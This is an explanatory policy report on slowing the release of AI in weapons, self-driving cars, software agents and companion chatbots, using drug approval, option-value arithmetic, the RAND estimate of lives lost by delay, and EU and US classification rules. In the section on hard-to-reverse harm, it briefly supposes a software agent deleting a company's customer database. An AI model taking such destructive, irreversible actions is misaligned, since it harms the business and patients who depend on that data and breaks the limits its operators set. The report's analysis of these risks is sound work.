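# Slower Rollout and Conservative Capability Thresholds for AI in Defence, Autonomous Systems and Emotionally Sensitive Uses

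## What slower rollout and conservative thresholds mean

Slower rollout and conservative thresholds are two ways of being careful with artificial intelligence (AI) where an error can kill or injure people, deprive them of their rights or do them lasting psychological harm. Slower rollout means releasing a new system later than possible, or releasing it to a few users first and to the rest only if things go well. A threshold is a set level on a measure of what a system can do or how reliably it does it. A threshold is conservative if doubt counts against release, so that those who want to release the system bear the burden of proof.

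The case for such caution starts from harms that nobody can undo. A company can quickly patch a faulty program, but the patch does nothing for a person the program has already killed. The case against it is that waiting also harms people if the new system would have saved lives in the meantime, and that in a war or an arms race the other side may not wait. Each claim is plainly true of some uses, and much of the disagreement is about which uses those are.

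### The three domains

In this report, defence means weapons and the software that helps soldiers choose targets. Armed forces also use AI for paperwork, where mistakes are usually no more serious than in civilian paperwork. The central term is *autonomous weapon system*, which the Pentagon defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes this definition, which includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override. Other governments and groups use competing definitions, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* traces this confusion through a decade of stalled international talks.

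Autonomous systems, the second domain, have two parts that look quite different. One is self-driving vehicles. The glossary of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places them under "embodied intelligence", the class of systems that interact with the physical world through sensors, robots, vehicles or industrial equipment.

The other part is software agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions like an ordinary chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that, with little or no human oversight, plans towards a goal, adapts as it works through many steps, and changes things around it, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing work to other agents. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The *International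 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these tools and the code that joins them to the model are usually called "scaffolding". The car and the agent belong together because each takes a long run of small actions that no person approves one by one.

Many agents run on a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label within months as more capable ones are released. The model is distinct from the system around it, which includes the user interface, the content filters and any tools the developer has attached. A developer can apply caution to either, for example by withholding the model altogether or by releasing it without giving it access to a bank account.

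The third domain is emotionally sensitive use, meaning chatbots that people turn to in distress or for company. A *companion chatbot* is one that its maker designs, or its user adopts, for a continuing personal or emotional relationship. California's legal definition, as set out in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, is based on what the system can do. With several exemptions, it covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many conversations. New York's law also refers to whether the chatbot retains the user's history or starts conversations unprompted. California's law omits those features and so applies slightly more broadly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. These definitions matter because someone who confides every night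 in a general-purpose assistant may be using a companion chatbot that falls outside all of them.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that companion apps have tens of millions of users. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes emotional and relational harms among adults as well as minors, although the most public tragedies have involved children.

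### Four tools of caution

Stricter review means that someone with the power to refuse approval examines the evidence before anyone uses the system. It matters a good deal whether the reviewer works for the developer or for the state.

Reviewers check a system against a threshold. The threshold can be a ceiling, a level of dangerous capability at which the system needs extra safeguards or is not released. It can also be a floor, a level of proven performance that the system must reach before anyone may use it for the task.

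Staged rollout limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. The developer begins with a small group, a single city or a narrow set of powers. At each gate between stages, someone decides whether to continue, stop or withdraw, based on conditions they wrote down beforehand. Pausing at a gate has what economists call option value, because it keeps the choice open until people know more.

Human oversight of a running system takes one of two forms. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, while a human *on the loop* watches the system act and can intervene. A shopping agent has a human in the loop if it asks its user before every purchase, and on the loop if it shops while the user follows its log. The same machine can run either way. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company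 has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage, which puts that person in the loop. The people who field a weapon therefore partly decide how much autonomy it has. US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, although many assume it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Neither form suits a companion chatbot well, since a person who approved each reply would be reading a private conversation.

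### A new drug as an example

Drug approval in the United States combines all four tools, and has done so long enough for people to debate the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides once before researchers test a drug on people and again before the company may sell it.

For the earlier decision, the developer hands over its animal data, its manufacturing information and its plan for the study. A team of specialists then has 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a "clinical hold", for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk. After that come the stages:

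| Stage | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

The figures come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. Multiplying the shares together implies that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. So developers drop most candidates before final review.

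That final review takes 6 to 10 months once the application is complete. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results, and a senior official decides. To meet the agency's threshold for "safe", a drug's benefits must outweigh its risks. The agency accepts that some uncertainty will remain when it decides, notably about rare and serious side effects, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biologic Products*.

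That uncertainty remains because trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Somebody therefore has to keep watching for side effects after approval. A doctor decides on each prescription, roughly like a human in the loop, and the FDA monitors the safety of drugs on the market, roughly like a human on the loop.

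Each of the four tools makes up for a weakness in the others. Without the stages, reviewers would have little but animal data, and without a threshold, they would have no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Monitoring can reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000, which might otherwise stay hidden for years.

The comparison with drugs has limits. The pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the one tested in the trial, but a developer may update an AI model every few months, and evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one. In defence, an adversary may also be trying to get the technology first, which has no parallel in treating a disease.

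### Who can apply the tools, and why they disagree

The *developer* acts earliest and knows most about the model. It can withhold a model, remove a feature or forbid certain uses in its terms of service. Several developers have published safety frameworks that describe when they would do so, but the commitments can be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one framework requires a governance body to judge the safety case adequate before deployment, but does not clearly commit the developer to putting development on hold.

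The *buyer or operator* decides what to purchase, which capabilities to switch on and whether to keep a person in the loop. The Pentagon, the largest example, set out six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who work on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, so the survey suggests uneven practice more than neglect. The division that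 teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

A *regulator* such as the FDA can stop a product even if its maker and buyer object, but only within the powers a *legislature* has granted. A legislature can bind everybody at once, as California's did for companion chatbots, but it usually moves more slowly than the technology and has to write definitions that will still make sense after the next model comes out.

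These four parties can read the same test results and reach different decisions because different mistakes hurt them. A developer that waits loses customers to a competitor, and a military buyer that waits may lose a battle. A regulator that approves a bad product must answer to the people it hurt, but people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never learn of it. The parties also disagree about who should make the final decision. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy directing its officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. A developer that wants its own limits to apply to military use cannot easily sign such a contract, and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic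 followed within weeks.

### The case against waiting

The most exact version of the claim that delay harms people comes from medicine. Regulators conventionally require a trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work. A stricter limit passes fewer useless drugs but, for a trial of a given size, also rejects more good ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on death and disability from various diseases in the United States to estimate the harm from each kind of error, then calculated the limit that would minimise the expected total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assume no existing therapy, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the convention. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

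This result should trouble both camps. A threshold can be far too cautious, and people can die as a result even if nobody can identify them. But the same method calls for more caution where the alternative is tolerable. The right threshold depends on what happens to people while they wait. A self-driving car should be compared with human drivers, and a chatbot with whatever help a lonely or distressed person would otherwise have had, which may be a therapist or nothing. The analogy with drugs weakens when the harm falls on others. A patient takes a risky drug in the hope of a cure, but a bystander near a wrongly chosen target did not consent to the risk or expect to benefit from it.

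The argument from rivalry is harder to quantify. The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It estimates neither risk, so readers have to take this ranking on trust. Based on the ranking, the strategy calls for vendors to be able to supply their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, the same time the FDA has to decide whether a drug trial may begin. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Its better argument is that soldiers who try a system in the field produce evidence within days that a laboratory might not produce in years. That holds as long as the early failures are small enough to learn from.

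Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports fuller reasons from British speakers at a public panel on military AI. Major General Rupert Jones described command as a race in which the side that decides faster gains momentum, even if its decisions are imperfect. Henry Gates of Helsing, a defence company, thought that a country without such weapons would have little say in the rules for them. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu went furthest, arguing that if a machine applies the laws of war more accurately than a soldier, it becomes unethical not to delegate to it. He called it "a choice to lose" to keep a human in the loop as warfare speeds up.

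Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, replied that speed undermines control. People are more likely to trust a machine's output when they have little time to overrule it, a tendency known as automation bias. She also thinks today's systems are not good enough for lethal use.

The two sides are closer on method than they sound. Dear's argument relies on a threshold, since it applies only once somebody has measured the machine against soldiers and found it better. Jones wants a staged rollout, in which the armed forces begin in the back office and move on to weapons after they have gained confidence. They disagree with Schwarz about where the threshold should be and how long each stage should last. The argument from rivalry is strongest where an enemy exists and speed decides the outcome, so it is weaker for companion chatbots, which have commercial competitors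 but no enemy.

Whether the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks in a particular use therefore depends on facts that differ between domains. One is how much of the harm people could repair afterwards, and at what cost. Another is whether tests before release can measure the danger, or the reliability, accurately enough to make a threshold useful. It also matters whether the early stages of a rollout reveal faults while few people are exposed, and whether the person overseeing the system notices an error in time to stop it. These considerations must be weighed against how many people a month of delay hurts and what a rival would do with that month.

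## Hard-to-reverse harm and the case for waiting

Harm is hard to reverse if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take far more money, time or pain than preventing it. Most of the difficult cases are of the second kind, because people can restore many things with enough money and time. For example, a patient can relearn to walk after a car crash, but rehabilitation is far more expensive and painful than wearing a seat belt would have been.

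The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Permanence also doesn't matter much by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for government policy. Sunstein therefore suggests treating reversibility as a matter of cost, and permanence as something that makes a serious harm worse. He compares this with the rule American courts follow when someone asks them to freeze a situation before trial. The claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must also be serious.

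Severe harm can be quite easy to reverse. If a trading program loses a bank $50 million in a morning, $50 million will repair most of the damage. Delayed harm, which appears long after its cause, is hard to notice in time but may still be reversible. Lock-in means a practice has become too hard to abandon, and it can happen before anyone is hurt. A hospital that dismisses its triage nurses after buying triage software may find two years later that it cannot switch the software off, because nobody is left to do the work. If the software then turns out to be faulty, lock-in will prolong the harm.

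Comparing costs also works badly for some losses. Sunstein's examples include species, friendships and children, which people do not value in the way they value money. He argues that money is the wrong kind of replacement for them, though he does not claim that they are infinitely valuable. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a loss may be irreparable even when some remedy is possible, if the remedy is not enough, as with compensation for a death.

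### Four cases

Suppose targeting software marks a house as a command post, an officer approves the strike, and the strike kills a family. The deaths are hard-to-reverse harm by any definition, but the armed force can stop using the software the same afternoon. This matters a good deal to the case for waiting, because being able to halt a deployment limits the number of deaths.

Suppose that a software agent deletes a company's customer database. If engineers made a backup the night before, they can restore the data in a few hours and the company loses a day's orders. Without a backup, staff have to piece the records together from emails and invoices, and some are lost permanently. The agent did the same thing in both cases, but an inexpensive precaution made the harm reversible in the first. A rule that agents may work only on systems with backups they cannot alter or delete could therefore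 achieve more than delaying rollout by a year. Even with a good backup, though, if the database held a hospital's prescriptions, a patient could come to harm during the hours it takes to restore the data.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Unlike a mistaken strike, publishing weights is not itself a harm, and many people who download them put them to good use. But the developer can never recall the copies, so it gives up the power to stop any harm that comes later. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay on the reasoning behind delay, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop fuelling them from effects that somebody can reverse by trying. Nobody can reverse publication by collecting the copies. The danger may still fade as defences improve and newer models overtake the published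 one, though a developer that relies on this is making a forecast.

The definition is hardest to apply to emotional dependence. Someone might confide in a chatbot every night for eight months and gradually stop seeing friends, without any single evening causing the harm. If they stopped using it, the dependence might fade within weeks, or the friendships might never recover. If the company abruptly switched the chatbot off, that might cause fresh distress. Whether this counts as hard to reverse depends on how difficult recovery is compared with prevention, which only evidence about real users can settle.

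### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for waiting has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo some of the harms that a new system might do.
2. Time or trials will bring knowledge about whether the system does them.
3. The expected loss that waiting avoids is greater than the benefit it forgoes.
4. Waiting really prevents the harm.

If all four claims are true of a system, its developer should wait. The claims are about particular systems, so an argument that works for published weights may fail for a self-driving car.

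Economists worked out the reasoning behind the first three premises using the example of a forest. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Logging can't be undone, but a forest left standing this year can still be cut down next year. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has a value beyond that of the trees, because they can still act on what they learn. This extra value is often called "option value", and a pause between the stages of a rollout has it for the same reason. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the more exact term "quasi-option value" because economists also use "option value" for other things.

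The chapter gives an example with invented numbers. If the forest turns out to contain something precious, such as valuable genetic material, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, clearing it yields 140 and preserving it yields 60. People who wait can make the better choice in either case, while those who commit at the start, in either direction, will have made the worse choice in one of them.

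The same reasoning applies to an AI system that yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The chance that it is harmful is 0.2, and nobody knows at the start whether it is. Suppose the developer cannot withdraw the system after release, so a harmful one goes on to do 100 in damage. Deploying now yields 20 in benefits less an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, for an expected value of zero. If the developer waits one period and learns whether the system is harmful, it loses the first period's benefit but releases the system only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

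Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw a harmful system after one period, which limits the damage to 20. Deploying now brings 10 in the first period, minus an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4, plus 8 from continuing in the second period if the system proves safe. The total is 14, so the developer should not wait in this case.

| Choice | Cannot withdraw, harm costs 100 | Can withdraw after one period, harm costs 20 |
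|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 − 4 + 8 = 14 |
| Wait one period and learn the type | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The bottom row shows that waiting has no benefit if the developer learns nothing from it. After an idle period, the developer that cannot withdraw its system faces the same gamble with less to win. Releasing the system is then worth 10 − 20 = −10, so its best choice is never to release it, which is worth zero, the same as deploying at the start. The developer that can withdraw its system loses 8 by waiting. The OECD chapter makes the general point that there is no gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

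An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can lead to the wrong decision because it leaves out option value. Suppose the harm from the system nobody can withdraw is 80 instead of 100. Deploying now is then worth 20 − 16 = 4, so a developer choosing only between releasing the system now and never releasing it would release it. Waiting is still worth 8, which makes it the better choice. In this example the two methods give different answers when the harm is between 60 and 100, and the same answer otherwise.

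The value of waiting depends on how reliable the new knowledge is, as well as on whether it arrives. Suppose the developer of the 100-cost system spends the waiting period on a test that passes every safe system but misses half of the harmful ones. Releasing whatever passes is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 100) = −1, so the developer would do better never to release anything. The test has to catch more than about 56% of harmful systems for waiting to be worth anything. If it catches 90%, waiting is worth 6.2. To justify delaying a release for "further testing", a developer therefore has to say what the tests could find and how often they would find it.

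The size of option value in real cases is far from clear. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found a positive option value for tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger value in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the value of being able to wait and learn came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. Neither finding transfers directly to AI, but the Costa Rican result is a useful warning against relying on option value before estimating the ordinary harms and benefits.

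The theory is strongest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a set of weights. When the decision is how much to release, the case for holding back can fail, for example if people care strongly about a steady stream of benefits over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the theory still applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, and that it applies whenever more flexibility makes information more valuable.

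### Permanent losses on both sides

The precautionary principle turns the worry about permanent harm into a rule. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions omit the cost-effectiveness condition and put the whole burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new.

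Sunstein objects that precautions harm people too. Measures against climate change may lead a country to build more nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks, and money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered. A regulator who considers the risks of both acting and not acting will often find what Sunstein calls "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A principle that forbids every risk of permanent harm then forbids both acting and failing to act. It seems to give guidance only because people consider one risk and overlook the other. For self-driving cars, the overlooked risk is that human drivers also kill people.

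Defenders of precaution reply that the two sides are often far from equal. *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a post by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, argues that drilling offshore oil wells risks a catastrophe, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. The example is a little too simple, since conservation measures have downsides too, but the reply is sound for many uses of AI. If a company makes its software agent ask before it deletes files, users lose a few seconds each time, which does no serious harm. Accepting this reply means accepting Sunstein's main point, though. People have to compare both sides to know that one is much worse, and a principle that considers only one side doesn't provide that comparison.

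In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes replacing the broad precautionary principle with two narrower ones. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. Both principles withstand the objection to the broad one because they account for what precautions sacrifice. How much to give up for the option depends on the details, including any permanent losses from the precaution itself.

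His favourite example, climate change, shows that caution can mean acting early. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better science lets the damage build up and loses options it could have kept by acting sooner. With AI models, waiting usually keeps options open, because a developer that holds a model back can still release it next year. But where people are already dying from a problem that the system would reduce, the case is closer to climate change, because each year of waiting adds irreversible losses.

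### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Many faults appear only when people use a system. Users do things that testers never thought of, and small trials miss rare harms from software just as they do with drugs. Self-driving cars are a difficult case because of how far developers would have to drive them to prove them safe in advance. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research which found that covering enough miles on real roads would take decades or longer. A regulator that demanded such proof before deployment would in effect ban the cars.

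David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is a more serious objection than the simple point about learning by use, because it implies that people learn what they needed to know only after the technology has become hard to change.

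The usual reply is to let a few people use the system first. In the worked example, suppose that the developer that cannot withdraw its system releases it to a tenth of its users in the first period, and that benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users. The trial brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the system proves safe, everyone gets it in the second period, which adds an expected benefit of 8, as before. The total is about 7, only about 1 less than in the ideal case, where the developer learns whether the system is safe without a trial.

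Collingridge's own remedy was broadly similar. He expected people to keep making mistakes about new technologies, so he wanted them to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply. Keeping some triage nurses on staff, even if the software looks excellent, would be one such choice.

Short, small trials can reveal harms that appear quickly in a small group, but they miss others. Dependence that takes eight months to form will not appear in a six-week trial. Some effects exist only at scale, such as thousands of trading programs reacting to one another. A small trial also gives no protection when a single copy is enough to cause the full harm. For example, a developer cannot limit the release of model weights to a small group of the public, because any recipient could copy and share them.

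### What delay costs: the RAND estimate

The most cited estimate of lives lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

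Kalra and Groves's model calculates the number of road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much Americans will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how fast self-driving cars will spread and how fast they will improve. RAND stresses that the model does not predict any of these inputs. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of assumptions to see whether the answer changed.

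It hardly did. Over 15 years the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years it did so in every one that they explored, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of lives, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* relates. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios in detail:

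| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, about as many as would be lost on American roads in 14 years at the 2016 rate of just over 37,000 deaths a year. The main reason is that drivers replace their cars slowly. By the time the technology becomes really good, they have had 15 years to start switching under the early policy, but have not begun under the late one. Faster learning matters less in this pair of scenarios, because the cars become nearly perfect only five years later if nobody may buy them. Few of the lives are saved because the first cars are slightly safer.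 If self-driving cars covered 5% of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year.

The result would change if the cars could become much safer quickly without wide use, because a regulator could then require near perfection with little delay. Kalra and Groves acknowledge this possibility but consider it implausible because the software learns from miles driven on the road. The crash records of today's driverless cars are the natural place to check whether they were right, because those fleets are tiny compared with the country's total traffic.

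Kalra warned that public anger over one bad crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry and so cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. She concluded that the right time to deploy the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her position is much more moderate than readers would infer from the headline number, and people who quote the number tend to leave it out.

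A more serious problem is that the model takes the cars' safety as given. A real regulator has to find it out, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver. If road tests cannot prove a car safe before deployment, they cannot prove that it is 10% safer either. A regulator who applied the permissive policy might approve a car that was actually 10% more dangerous, and the comparison of the two policies leaves out such mistakes. The estimate therefore supports a moderate threshold but offers little guidance on how much proof to require that a car has met it.

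Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this, said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, and funded the study from gifts and its own income. The study was also peer reviewed. The conflict of interest matters less than it would if the conclusion rested on the authors' judgement, because anyone can run the model with different assumptions.

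The RAND estimate is limited as an argument about AI in general because it covers a case that favours early release. Cars already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, a well-measured toll that self-driving cars could reduce, and the authorities can order a dangerous model off the road. Delaying a companion chatbot or a shopping agent by a year also has downsides, but nobody has shown that they are similar in kind or size. Anyone who argues for fast release because delay kills should be able to identify who would die and estimate how many.

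### When a rival will not wait

A developer that accepts these arguments may still doubt that its own restraint will prevent any harm. If a competitor is about to release a similar system, the harm will happen anyway, and waiting may only remove the more careful party from the competition. Companies make this argument about each other and governments about foreign powers, as the Pentagon did in its January strategy.

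In the worked example, the value of waiting depends on what a competitor does. Suppose that, in the case of the system nobody can withdraw, a competitor releases an equally risky system in the first period with probability *r*, and that a second release would add no further harm. The public benefits whoever supplies the system, so for the public waiting is now worth 8 × (1 − *r*), while releasing now is worth zero. Waiting is worth less as the competitor's release becomes more likely, but it is never worse than releasing now.

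The calculation changes for a developer that cares about the whole harm but earns only its own benefits. If the competitor goes ahead, a developer that waited counts the expected harm of 20, earns nothing in the first period and earns 10 in the second, for a total of −10. The value of waiting is then 8 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r*, or 8 − 18*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds four ninths, about 44%. Between that point and certainty, a pause would still be good for the public but bad for the company that paused. A developer can therefore sincerely want everyone to wait but refuse to wait alone. A rule that binds all the competitors solves this problem, but appealing to each one's conscience probably does not.

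The argument from rivalry is much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot badly hurts one user in 10,000, a company that keeps it from a million teenagers prevents about 100 such injuries. A reckless competitor would cancel out that benefit only if all the teenagers switched to its product. Car and drug manufacturers also have rivals, and few people think this excuses them from testing their products.

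The value of *r* can also change. A competitor may be hurrying because it expects the developer to hurry, so a pause it can observe could slow both down. A developer that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on tests without losing its lead. But neither side can easily see what the other is doing in its laboratories, and a promise that nobody can check will not lower *r* by much.

In war, waiting may mean losing far more than one period's benefit. A country without a weapon its enemy has may lose soldiers or territory, and some of those losses are as permanent as any a faulty weapon could cause. Sunstein's point that both waiting and acting can cause irreversible losses then applies fully, and option value alone is not enough to decide between them. But the people who estimate how soon the enemy will have the weapon often want to field their own, and their evidence is usually secret.

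## How a use is classed as high-stakes

Nobody can examine every spam filter as closely as a weapon, so lawmakers and officials have to decide which uses of AI deserve stricter treatment. They mainly do this by listing particular uses, describing the effects that make any use serious, or banning a use outright. The European Union's AI Act lists some uses and bans others, while the US government applies a test of effects to AI in its own agencies. These methods classify uses, whereas the risk levels that developers publish classify models by what they can do.

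The Act's label is "high-risk" and the American one is "high-impact". Both cover many high-stakes uses and some milder ones, but leave out some uses that can kill people.

### The European list

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act in two ways. The first depends on the product it belongs to. Some of the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess a product, such as a machine or a medical device, before it is sold. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one.

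The other way is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The entries on essential services, for example, include software that decides who qualifies for public benefits, scores people's credit or sets priorities for ambulances. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as it stood after amendments in July 2026.

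The EU's legislators wrote the list, but the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, is the first to apply it. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission defines as the use described in the provider's documentation. A system with a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for somebody else's assessment. Software that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify for this exception, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The exception never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and show the reasoning to national authorities on request.

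Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI* explains that the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor the system. For most uses in Annex III, the provider certifies its own compliance. The law firm adds that a company that classifies its product too strictly spends money needlessly and may miss its market, while one that classifies it too leniently risks large fines. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples, but drafts appeared only in May.

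The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III duties (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for those covering AI in regulated products (a year later). Until December 2027, a company can sell ambulance-dispatch software in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though other laws still apply.

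### The European bans and the military exclusion

Article 5, by contrast, bans some uses no matter how well a system has been tested. Its original eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for two more bans, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

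One of the Act's original bans covers the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble explains that the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employees and students have little power to refuse.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of an email. The guidelines also keep the medical exception narrow. A therapeutic device may qualify, but a tool that looks for burnout across a workforce does not. Outside work and education, inferring emotions from biometric data is high-risk but lawful.

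Neither the list nor the bans apply to the armed forces. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so a law covering armies would have been hard to pass. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-analysis software to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police force's use of it.

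### The American test of effects

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum covers the agencies' own AI and places no duties on private companies that sell to the public. It classes AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as civil rights, access to housing or employment, or health and safety.

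The memo also contains a list, so it differs less from the European approach than it first appears. Officials must presume that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects, but they can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. An administration can easily shorten such a list. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that this one omits earlier entries on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent.

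For each high-impact use, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help to develop the system reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
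7. Take feedback from users and the public.

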